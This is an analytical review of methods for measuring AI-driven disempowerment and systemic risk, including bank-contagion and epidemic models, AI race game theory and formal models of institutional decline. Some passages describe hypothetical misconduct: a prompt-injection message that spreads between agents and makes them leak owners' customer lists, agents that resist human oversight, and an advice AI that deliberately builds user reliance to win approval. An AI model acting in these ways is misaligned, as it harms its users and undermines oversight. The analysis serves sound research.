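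Indicators such as the wage share are easy to collect and hard to fake, but each can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In the simulated town in Pokhara, for example, tourism lowered the wage share. These indicators could also miss people losing influence over decisions while keeping their income.

Combining several measures into one index requires choosing how much weight to give each. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 40% while voter turnout rises from 60% to 80%, an index that weights them equally stays at 60. Someone who thinks people's influence comes from the economy's dependence on their work would call this a disaster, while someone who trusts elections would see an improvement. Choosing the weights means taking a side in this disagreement, so the index can't be used to settle it.

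Influence is also causal. Voters influence pensions if the government would have set them differently had voters wanted something else. Researchers can approximate this by looking at many policies. If governments adopt 60% of the proposals that most voters support and 30% of those that most oppose, the 30-point difference is a rough measure of responsiveness. A steady fall in that difference would be more direct evidence of disempowerment than any wage figure. But officials or companies may favour the popular proposals for their own reasons. And if companies use AI to shape what the public wants, opinion and policy will agree more often while the public's influence declines. Researchers therefore also need to measure where opinions come from.

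### Historical comparisons

Researchers can compare AI with earlier technologies whose effects are already known. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares AI's spread with that of computers, electric motors and the internet, all of which changed what work people did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the IT revolution eventually led to robust growth in jobs and real wages. Similar growth is a reasonable starting expectation for AI, but the IT revolution is weaker evidence about AI's effect on people's influence, because computers left employers and states as dependent on people as before.

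Rentier states are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, and researchers can compare countries before and after they discovered oil, but the conclusion depends largely on which countries they choose. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, which shows that citizens can keep their influence even when the state has a large income that doesn't come from their work. Other oil states had weak institutions before they found oil, so oil may have little to do with their later lack of democracy. A fair comparison would choose countries by their circumstances before the discovery, regardless of how they turned out, and few cases would qualify.

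Even a clear result for oil would apply only partly to AI. A rentier state can fund itself with oil but still needs loyal officials and soldiers, whereas AI might replace them too. Oil states also face some pressure from trading partners that depend on their own workers, and that pressure would weaken if AI reduced this dependence everywhere at once. With a formal model of institutional decline, researchers could at least state which of these differences ought to matter.

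### How long the evidence takes

By June 2026, economists had data on millions of workers covering the 43 months since ChatGPT's release, but still disagreed about whether AI was holding back young people's careers. Effects on political influence would be slower and noisier, and would reach whole countries at once.

Suppose an index of human influence falls by one point a year, and random events typically move it three points up or down in any given year. With $n$ yearly readings, the standard error of the estimated trend is

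$$3\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

After five readings the standard error of the estimated trend is 0.95, almost as large as the trend itself. After eight it is 0.46, and the trend passes the usual threshold of two standard errors. By then the index has dropped seven points, and researchers still haven't shown that AI is the reason. A government could act at one standard error, which would take about five readings, but that threshold would produce a false alarm in roughly one of every six countries where nothing was wrong.

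Early data can mislead about the direction of AI's effects too. As *AI and the Two Margins of Work* emphasises, job losses tend to appear before new jobs, partly because many of the new jobs are in firms that don't exist yet. A labour market may therefore look worse in the third year of a transition than it will in the twentieth. Early data probably make the effects on influence look better than they will turn out to be, because early growth figures could be reassuring.

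The harm from waiting for evidence depends on whether people can still undo the change when the evidence arrives. If firms turn out to have stopped training beginners for ten years, a government can still pay for apprenticeships, though the people who missed out will have been harmed. But if voters are losing influence over the government, they would have to demand a correction themselves, and they become less able to get one each year they wait for firmer evidence.

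## Methods borrowed from finance and epidemiology

Bank regulators and epidemiologists have to judge how bad a crisis could get before it ends, so they use facts about the parties involved and the links between them to estimate how failures or infections might spread. Some of their methods might work for AI, but "systemic risk" means something different in European AI law than it does in finance.

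### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failures spread through a whole system, so one bank's failure isn't systemic if the other banks carry on as before. The EU AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a risk must be specific to those models' advanced capabilities, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread through the products that companies build on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ basic calculations. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

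A model can pose a systemic risk in the financial sense without counting as one under the EU AI Act, and the reverse is also possible. If every lender in a country used the same small credit-scoring model, a flaw in it would lead them all to make the same mistakes, but the model would be far too small to count under the Act. A powerful model that helped one group build a weapon would count, even if no failure spread from one AI system to another. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of single models, whereas decades of research in finance have focused on interactions. They want regulators to also consider models that fail together and models built into platforms and institutions.

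Researchers gather evidence on the Act's four risks one model at a time. In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues presented a public dashboard that grades 18 models on these risks (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded them in several ways, placed them in realistic work settings, and scored each model's responses. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 87.9 out of 100, but 73.1 when the dashboard counted only its lowest score on each item. The other models' scores fell by 17 to 37 points. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest of several scores can't be above their average. A model with an independent 90% chance of responding safely to each of five versions would average 90 but score 59 on this worst-case measure.

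The dashboard can help show which models would more readily assist with an attack. Its users can adjust the grades for each model's general capability, but not for how many people use the model or what other models are doing. Two equally capable models that respond alike get the same grade, even if one has ten users and the other has a hundred million. Emmerson and colleagues say the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk. Of the 21 people who tried it, only ten reported understanding what the score doesn't represent.

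### How losses spread between banks

*Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) introduced the standard method for tracing losses through a network of debts. The method calculates what each bank can pay if all debts fall due at once. A bank that can't pay in full divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each one. Amounts in the example below are in millions of dollars.

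| Bank | Cash | Debts | Amount it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 to B, 40 to C | 40 |
| B | 30 | 80 to C | 54 |
| C | 10 | 90 to depositors | 80 |

Bank A pays 24 to B and 16 to C. B then has 54, which isn't enough to pay C the 80 it owes. C ends up with 80, so its depositors lose 10, although they never dealt with A. In general, if bank $i$ has cash $e_i$ and owes $\bar{p}_i$ in total, it pays

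$$p_i = \min\Big(\bar{p}_i,\; e_i + \sum_j \Pi_{ji}\,p_j\Big),$$

where $\Pi_{ji}$ is the share of bank $j$'s payments that goes to bank $i$. If banks owe one another in a circle, each payment depends on the others, and researchers repeat the calculation until the payments stop changing. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

If A had paid its debts in full, B would have had 10 left over and C 40. That 50, plus the 10 that the depositors lost, equals the 60 that A failed to pay. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) explains that the basic method only redistributes losses, but later versions add bankruptcy costs. If each failed bank lost a tenth of its assets to these costs, C's depositors would lose 26 instead of 10.

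In this method, a bank passes on losses only when it can't pay. DebtRank, introduced in 2012, lets losses spread earlier. Suppose a bank with capital of 20 has lent 10 to a borrower that loses 40% of its own capital. The loan is now riskier, so in a simple version the bank writes it down by 40%. The bank loses 4, a fifth of its capital, so its own lenders write down their loans to it by a fifth. A bank's DebtRank is the share of the network's economic value that its distress could affect. The original version let each bank pass on losses only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, removed this limit because it led to underestimates in some networks.

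Losses can also spread between banks that have never lent to each other. A bank in trouble may sell assets quickly, lowering their price and hurting every other bank that holds them. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, consider this almost surely more important than losses spreading through loans. Several creditors share the loss on a bad loan, so each loses less, whereas asset prices fall further as more banks fail. Glasserman and Young, in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, also estimate that links between banks add little to expected losses unless, among other things, the banks differ greatly in size.

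### Stress tests and joint distress

In a stress test, regulators imagine a bad scenario, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital left. Testing banks one by one misses how their losses would affect one another, just as testing AI models one by one misses how the models would interact. A systemic stress test includes those effects between banks. *Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* applies this method to the largest institutions that held the government debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The simulated events closely matched the timeline of the 2010–12 debt crisis. But the researchers had estimated the model's parameters from data on the same crisis, so the match is closer to calibration than validation.

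Other methods measure joint distress, meaning how often institutions get into trouble at the same time. Suppose two banks' share prices each fall sharply on 5% of days. If the falls were independent, both would happen on the same day 0.25% of the time. If both happen on 2% of days, each bank's shares are eight times as likely as usual to fall sharply on a day when the other's do. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) notes that methods based on public data can't measure how much cascades contribute. The two banks' shares might fall together because one bank owes the other money or because both have lent to the same builders.

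### Banks as an ecosystem

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May compared the banking system to a food web. In 1972, May had shown that a large web of randomly linked species can become unstable as it becomes more complex, whereas many ecologists had assumed that complexity made food webs more stable. Even if each species would recover from a disturbance on its own, the web becomes unstable once $m\alpha^2 > 1$, where $m$ is the average number of links per species and $\alpha$ is their average strength. With links of strength 0.3, a web with ten links per species is stable ($10 \times 0.09 = 0.9$) and one with twelve is not ($1.08$).

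Haldane and May also showed that diversification can make each bank safer but the system more fragile. Suppose there are five kinds of asset, each with a 1% chance of collapsing, and five banks that each hold a different one. Each bank has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is one in 10 billion. If every bank instead holds a fifth of each asset, then by their formula, each bank's chance of failing falls to about one in 400 million. But because the banks now hold the same assets, they would all fail together, so the chance that all five fail is also one in 400 million, about 26 times what it was before. Before the 2008 crisis, banks had come to hold similar assets and to manage the risks with the same kind of statistical model.

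The physicist Neil Johnson objected in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, he argues that tiny changes in the assumptions of such models can turn a stable system into an unstable one. The links between banks can also change as fast as the banks themselves, which standard models of food webs and epidemics don't allow for. He wants rigorous tests against financial data before anyone bases policy on the analogy. The economist Thomas Lux partly defends the analogy in *Network theory is sorely required*. He argues that similar patterns of connection can produce similar behaviour in very different systems, but also wants better data and research on how banks choose their connections.

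Johnson's objection would be at least as serious for AI agents, which could change trading partners within seconds. It matters less for the argument about diversity, which depends only on how far failures coincide, not on who is linked to whom.

### When every lender uses the same model

Suppose each of a hundred lenders has a 1% chance of failing in any year because its AI model wrongly predicts which borrowers will repay. The lenders might use a hundred models that fail independently, or they might all use the same one.

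| | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no lender fails in a year | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all lenders fail in a year | 1 in $10^{200}$ | 1% |

A test of any one lender would give the same 1% in both cases. A regulator who judged by past records would probably be misled into thinking the shared model was safer, because lenders that share a model have a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, while independent lenders would have about ten failures in that time.

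If the lenders were split evenly among five independent models, the chance that all of them would fail in a given year would drop to one in 10 billion, but the chance that at least twenty would fail together would rise from 1% to about 5%. The split is worthwhile if the other eighty can take over the failed lenders' customers.

When decision-makers rely on the same model, or on very similar ones, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

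Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A list of suppliers could therefore miss some of the dependence between models.

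The 33% baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 70% of models' errors on a question went to one answer and 15% to each of the other two, two independent models that both erred would agree 53.5% of the time ($0.7^2 + 2 \times 0.15^2$). *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that measured monoculture can virtually disappear depending on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers include.

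Correlated errors are also hard to interpret in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events. But when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Comparing the models with human forecasters on the same questions would help show how much of the correlation is specific to the models.

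If the hundred lenders all misjudge the same borrowers, they get into trouble together whatever the cause, but a regulator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the cause is shared training data, more varied models would help. If the borrowers are simply hard to judge, more varied models might not help, and the lenders would need more capital.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring at 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms shared a single model, 75% would get none. Some agreement among the models is desirable, because some applicants are unsuited to the job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because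 those who get offers have more to choose from.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, $R$, for the average number of people that one infected person infects. The same calculation works for AI agents that pass on a harmful instruction. Suppose a message persuades an agent to leak its owner's customer list and to forward the message. The agent contacts 20 others a day, each contact has a 2% chance of persuading the recipient, and the owner resets the agent after 5 days. Then

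$$R = 20 \times 0.02 \times 5 = 2.$$

The message infects about 2 new agents in the first round, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. If there are enough agents, it infects more than 1,000 in the tenth. If better training cuts the chance of persuasion to 0.8%, $R$ falls to 0.8, and the message reaches an average of only five agents, including the first, before it dies out.

Resetting agents after two days instead of five would also bring $R$ down to 0.8, as would cutting their contacts from 20 a day to eight. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) emphasises that more contacts can cancel out better defences. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the number of contacts grows with the number of agents. In the paper's analysis of such a forum, $R$ passes the threshold of 1 for even the most resistant model listed once there are more than ten agents.

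$R$ is an average, so it doesn't measure how much transmission varies between agents. If one agent in 20 infects 40 others and the rest infect nobody, $R$ is still 2, but 95% of outbreaks end with the first agent. Transmission among agents can be very uneven. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the three biggest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others.

How far the message spreads also depends on whether the agents run on the same model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents run an old version that always obeys the message, and the other 980 never do. The average chance of transmission is 2%, but the message can't spread beyond those 20. If all 1,000 run the same version, and each contact has a 2% chance of succeeding, any of them can catch it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a reset agent can become susceptible again, unlike a person who has become immune to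 measles. In the simplest epidemic model, the spread would then level off only when about half the agents were infected, since half of all contacts would be with agents that already had the message.

AI companies have an advantage over health authorities because they may be able to fix every copy of a model in a day. But anyone who finds a message that manipulates every copy may also be able to affect them all that quickly.

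### Data, units and past crises

Researchers in finance and epidemiology have information that AI researchers mostly lack. Banks have to report their capital and large loans, and doctors have to report certain diseases. Researchers in these fields can define and count events such as missed payments and positive laboratory tests, and they can compare many crises and epidemics.

A comparable map for AI would record which organisations use which models, for what decisions, and how long they could manage without them. Model providers can count a customer's requests but may not know what the customer does with the answers. Customers know how they use the answers but may not know which model is inside the software they bought. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists standards for identifying agents as missing infrastructure. Without such standards, investigators would struggle to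 trace which agents had been in contact with each other.

Regulators may be able to start without a full map of the connections between organisations. In their study of financial contagion, Young and Glasserman (2014) calculated limits on how much a network could amplify losses using only each bank's size, its borrowing relative to its capital, and the share of its debts owed to other financial institutions. An AI regulator could similarly start by asking each large organisation how much of its work depends on one model and how many days it could continue without it. The number of days would be the equivalent of a bank's capital, which absorbs losses before they reach anyone else.

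The regulator could then run a stress test. Suppose it asks the hundred lenders what they would do if their shared model were withdrawn tomorrow. Thirty say they would assess loans by hand, and seventy say they would switch to the same second provider. If that provider can take only twenty of them, the other fifty would have to stop lending. Each of the seventy could switch if the others didn't, so no lender could find the problem by checking only its own plan.

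Finding a good unit to count is harder. An outage has a clear beginning and end, so researchers can count how often two services fail together, but a model that approves bad loans might look fine for years, until the borrowers stop paying. There have also been few large incidents so far, one being the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, doubt that lessons transfer easily between fields. They think the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse will probably not occur in any other field, though pandemics and computer viruses may share one. This is a reason to borrow the reproduction number from epidemiology rather than maps of bank debts from finance. They study the risks by writing detailed scenarios about interacting AI in electricity grids and social welfare. In one, agents that trade electricity copy one another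 and make the market volatile. Regulators can use such scenarios to learn what to look for, but not to estimate how likely it is.

Good data and long experience haven't always been enough in the older fields either. Eisenberg and Noe published their method seven years before the worst of the financial crisis, but *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2015) notes that regulators had very limited information during the crisis about who owed what to whom. Regulators had mostly tried to make each bank safe individually. Popular methods for pricing complex financial contracts also assumed that trading these contracts didn't affect the market. After the crisis, international rules recommended extra capital for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

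During COVID-19, many forecasts of cases and deaths were badly wrong, partly because people changed their behaviour as the news changed. In the example with agents, owners who heard about the message might halve their agents' contacts, which would reduce $R$ from 2 to 1. They might also restore those contacts too soon. A forecast that treated the number of contacts as fixed would miss both changes.

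### Sudden failures and slow loss of influence

The borrowed methods suit some AI risks much better than others. They suit shared failures best, because researchers mainly need to know who relies on which model and how often the models' errors coincide. Cascades need more data, but regulators can trace an outage from one company to the next much as they trace a missed payment. Researchers can estimate a reproduction number for a harmful message that spreads between agents, as long as someone records the agents' contacts and resets.

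A slow loss of human influence fits these methods badly. It could count as systemic under Hacker and colleagues' proposed criteria, which include large scale, harm to the collective and difficulty of reversal. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the companies that replace people may be profitable and pay all their debts, so a contagion model would have no failure to trace. Epidemiologists could model how AI use spreads from firm to firm, but they would need another method to show whether each adoption leaves people with less influence.

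Stress tests could even give better results as the risk grows. Suppose a regulator tested how well the economy would cope with a pandemic that kept most people at home for a year. An economy that no longer needed their work would pass more easily than today's.

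## Formal economic and evolutionary models

Researchers can't experiment on an economy that has stopped needing human workers, or rerun the race to build advanced AI under different rules. But they can state their assumptions about such situations precisely and deduce what would follow. This can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, though not whether those assumptions are true.

### A race between two developers

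Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one is fast, it wins unless its haste causes a disaster, which destroys the prize. With a 20% risk of disaster, the fast developer expects 80 and the careful one expects nothing. If both are fast, the risk rises to 40%, which lowers the prize's expected value to 60, so each expects 30.

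| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | 0 |
| Be fast | 80 | 30 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets a higher payoff by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose to be fast and expect 30 each, when they could have had 50 each.

The result changes if the risk from a lone fast developer is above 50%. At 60%, for example, a fast developer with a careful rival gets only 40, so two careful developers have no reason to speed up. Two fast developers have no reason to slow down either, because one that slowed down alone would get nothing. Each developer wants to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful. So whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

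The result also depends on what the loser gets. The example gives the loser nothing, but a company that comes second might still do well in a world with safe AI. Nobody has measured the value of coming second either. With the original risks of 20% and 40%, being careful becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once coming second without a disaster is worth more than 60.

### Models of AI races

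Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed an early model of such a race among $n$ teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its project succeeds with probability $s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

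A team that cuts its safety slightly wins more often, but each win is more likely to end in disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely, and so does doubling $\mu$, which makes ability matter more than cutting corners.

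Information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. It also rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

These teams choose only once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, there is also an equilibrium in which firms pace themselves by keeping their capability at the threshold once they reach it. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium.

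Starting at the threshold, both firms do better by pacing if the effective risk of disaster per year exceeds

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

where $g$ is the speed of safety research relative to the firms' top speed, and $\alpha - \beta$ is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow at 20% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoff is 10% a year. Whether one firm would break ranks is a separate calculation. In the example with two developers, racing stayed stable at any risk below certainty because the one that slowed down got nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits when they fall behind, so a firm has more to lose from a disaster and more reason to pause.

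*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Each player compares deploying AI first with letting its rival do so, and the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. The disagreement seems to be about whether one side's restraint lowers the danger. If the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, holding back gives up the prize without lowering the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma analogy, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

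Most of these models give only the direction of an effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also calculates its size. In its model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1%. Gan attributes most of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership.

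But the 18 months and the 75% are inputs, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each company's neglect of the danger to the others would lead a company to turn down a reduction of up to 0.0075, but not one of 0.083. Gan's model attributes the difference to the contest, which would be a mistake if real companies race because they think the risk is small. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and reports that if the period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed behaviour.

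### Evolutionary models

In an evolutionary model, higher-earning strategies spread without developers having to calculate anything, because others copy them or because the firms that use them grow. In the original race example, being fast always earns more, so it takes over. If the disaster risk is instead 60% with one fast developer and 84% with two, the outcome depends on how many developers are fast at the start. Careful development earns more on average and spreads if that share is below about 56%; otherwise, fast development spreads.

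The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues have built a series of evolutionary race models. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need a certain number of rounds to reach a breakthrough. Safe developers give up some of their payoff each round and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe developer may be found out, in which case it gets nothing for that round.

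For example, if the benefit is 12 and safety costs 1, two safe teams earn 5 each per round. An unsafe team that is twice as fast as a safe rival earns 8, unless someone discovers that it is skipping safety. Leaving aside the final prize, the unsafe team still averages more than 5 if the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. Inspectors could try to raise that chance. In the 2019 model, however, the disaster harms only the unsafe team, so the model fits product failures and scandals better than a catastrophe that harms everyone.

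Researchers can test some of the models' behavioural assumptions on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice and to their own position in the race, and those behind chose the unsafe option more often. A small set of conditional strategies could reproduce these patterns. This supports modelling developers as responding to rivals, though the participants didn't risk a real catastrophe.

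In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applies natural selection to the AI systems themselves. He argues that it operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that pursue their own spread and influence, even if nobody wants such systems.

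The three conditions are enough for selection to happen, but they don't determine which traits it favours. Suppose 10% of AI agents resist human oversight. If firms copy these agents 20% more often than the others, the resistant agents make up about 81% of the population after twenty rounds of copying. If firms copy them 20% less often, they almost disappear. Dog breeding also meets the three conditions, but it has produced tame animals because breeders preferred them. So the argument depends on whether resisting oversight makes an agent more profitable, and on whether buyers and regulators notice the resistance.

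### Wages and influence under full automation

Economists have modelled what happens to wages when machines can do every job. The results depend heavily on how people and machines combine in production. The table gives the results under three assumptions for an economy with 60 workers, in which the number of machines grows from 40 to 400.

| How people and machines combine | Change in wages | Labour's share of income |
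|---|---|---|
| They do different jobs, and each makes the other more productive | +151% | 60% → 60% |
| A machine can replace a worker in any job | 0% | 60% → 13% |
| A machine can replace a worker, and both need a fixed supply of land | −26% | 48% → 10% |

The first row uses a standard formula in which output is $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, where $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. Labour's share is 60% in this formula however many machines there are, so an economist who chose it would have assumed from the start that the share can't fall. In the second row, output is $K + L$. In the third, it is $(K + L)^{0.8}$, because a fifth of the income goes to land.

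*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tasks of varying complexity, which machines gradually learn to do. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse. We can't tell which scenario is right from data on today's jobs and wages, because the data come from an economy in which machines are still far from that limit.

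Falling wages need not make people poor. If people own all 400 machines, and the land in the third row, they receive all the income in each row of the table. But this requires their property rights to survive when they no longer contribute any work, which many economic models take for granted. Even slow losses would add up. If, each year, taxes, fraud and new laws shifted 1% of people's remaining share of wealth to institutions that don't serve them, people would have about half of their original share after 70 years. At 5% a year, they would have less than 3%.

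Influence over government needs a separate model. Suppose citizens pay 60 in tax and could withhold it by striking, while meeting their demands would cost the government 20, so the government gives in. If AI companies then start paying another 900, the citizens' share of revenue drops to about 6%, but a strike would still cost the government 60, so it should still give in. It has reason to refuse only once AI replaces so much of the citizens' work that their taxes fall below 20. On these assumptions, comparisons with oil states measure the wrong thing when they use the citizens' share of revenue. That share could matter if a rich government cares less about losing 60 than a poor one does.

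### A model of policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how governments might lose the ability to overrule AI. AI systems that compete for attention would push emotional, short-term crises to the top of the agenda. Institutions would move their experts from prevention to emergency response, lose the ability to judge long-term problems, and leave more decisions to AI, which would weaken their judgement further.

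The central equation describes human decision-making capacity, $C$, from one year to the next:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and $U_t$ is 1 in years when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 8% and $\alpha$ at 9%. With full delegation and no use, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and falls below half its starting level after four years. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, and that standard remedies such as registers for contesting AI decisions delay this but don't prevent it.

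The equation has no term that could make capacity grow, so capacity stays level at best, and falls towards zero if institutions keep delegating at any steady rate. The model therefore assumes the decline it is supposed to explain. If institutions instead rebuilt 5% of their missing capacity each year by training people, capacity would level off at about 23% of its original level, even with full delegation. Sahoo also reports that a full redesign of institutions would let capacity recover, but the published equation doesn't allow any recovery.

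Sahoo took the two rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and fading skills. A ministry that relies on AI may not lose capacity at the same rate as a prison service that hands its work to contractors. Some of the conversions are also wrong. For example, Sahoo converts monthly skill losses of 5 to 20% to yearly losses of 8 to 12%, but 5% a month compounds to 46% a year. To support the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month, the paper cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which looks like a poor match.

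As evidence, Sahoo classifies US federal spending and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. The dollar figures can't match the percentages, because the federal government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. Even if prevention spending did fall, that would not show that expertise had declined or that AI would speed up the decline. The paper's indicators are more useful, because researchers could collect them now. They include how often people challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in prevention jobs.

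### Loss of control through advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether an AI that can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it. In the model, a user follows the AI's advice in some share of decisions, and this reliance can grow with use. The AI maximises the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Users who rely on the AI more approve of its answers more.

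In Oberman's example, building reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. It also raises reliance from 0% to 1%, which adds 0.01 points in every later round. The AI values each round at 95% of the one before. The later gains add up to 0.097 points in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so building reliance is worthwhile for the AI only in the longer one. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the AI builds reliance for about 64 rounds, until the user follows it in 47% of decisions, and then switches to the most helpful answers.

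Oberman proves several results about safeguards. Checking the user's reliance at launch can't limit the eventual loss of control unless the check accounts for the length of the relationship, because the AI's messages change reliance after launch. Wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. A permanent cap on reliance limits how much of the value they could secure on their own the user can lose, but the proven limit can be loose. With the AI's discounting as above, a cap of 1% guarantees that the user keeps at least four-fifths of that value, and a cap of 5% guarantees nothing. Neither memory wipes nor a cap undoes harm that has already happened.

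Unlike in the myopia model, reliance can rise or fall in this one, and whether the AI builds it depends on the parameter values. But the proofs assume that the user's goals stay the same and that the user either follows the advice or ignores it, never using it to form a different plan. The size of the approval bonus is also an assumption. If building reliance wins approval immediately, as users' ratings of their conversations with Claude suggest it might, the AI sacrifices nothing at first by building it, and the incentive remains however short the session is.

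The theorems concern one person and one AI. Oberman notes that the people who set a cap for a whole society would also use AI, so AI might come to influence the cap.

### What a model can show without an experiment

Two ideas from the philosophy of science help in judging these models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins argued that no model can be general, realistic and precise at once. He recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree on a result, he called it robust, because it probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

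However, agreement between models supports a result only if their simplifying assumptions are independent. As Orzack and Sober objected to Levins in 1993, models can also agree because they share a false assumption. Sahoo tested three sets of decline rates, found a point of no return after 8 to 50 years, and concluded that its existence is robust. But all three runs used an equation in which capacity can't grow, so they show that the timing depends on the rates but can't test whether the decline is inevitable.

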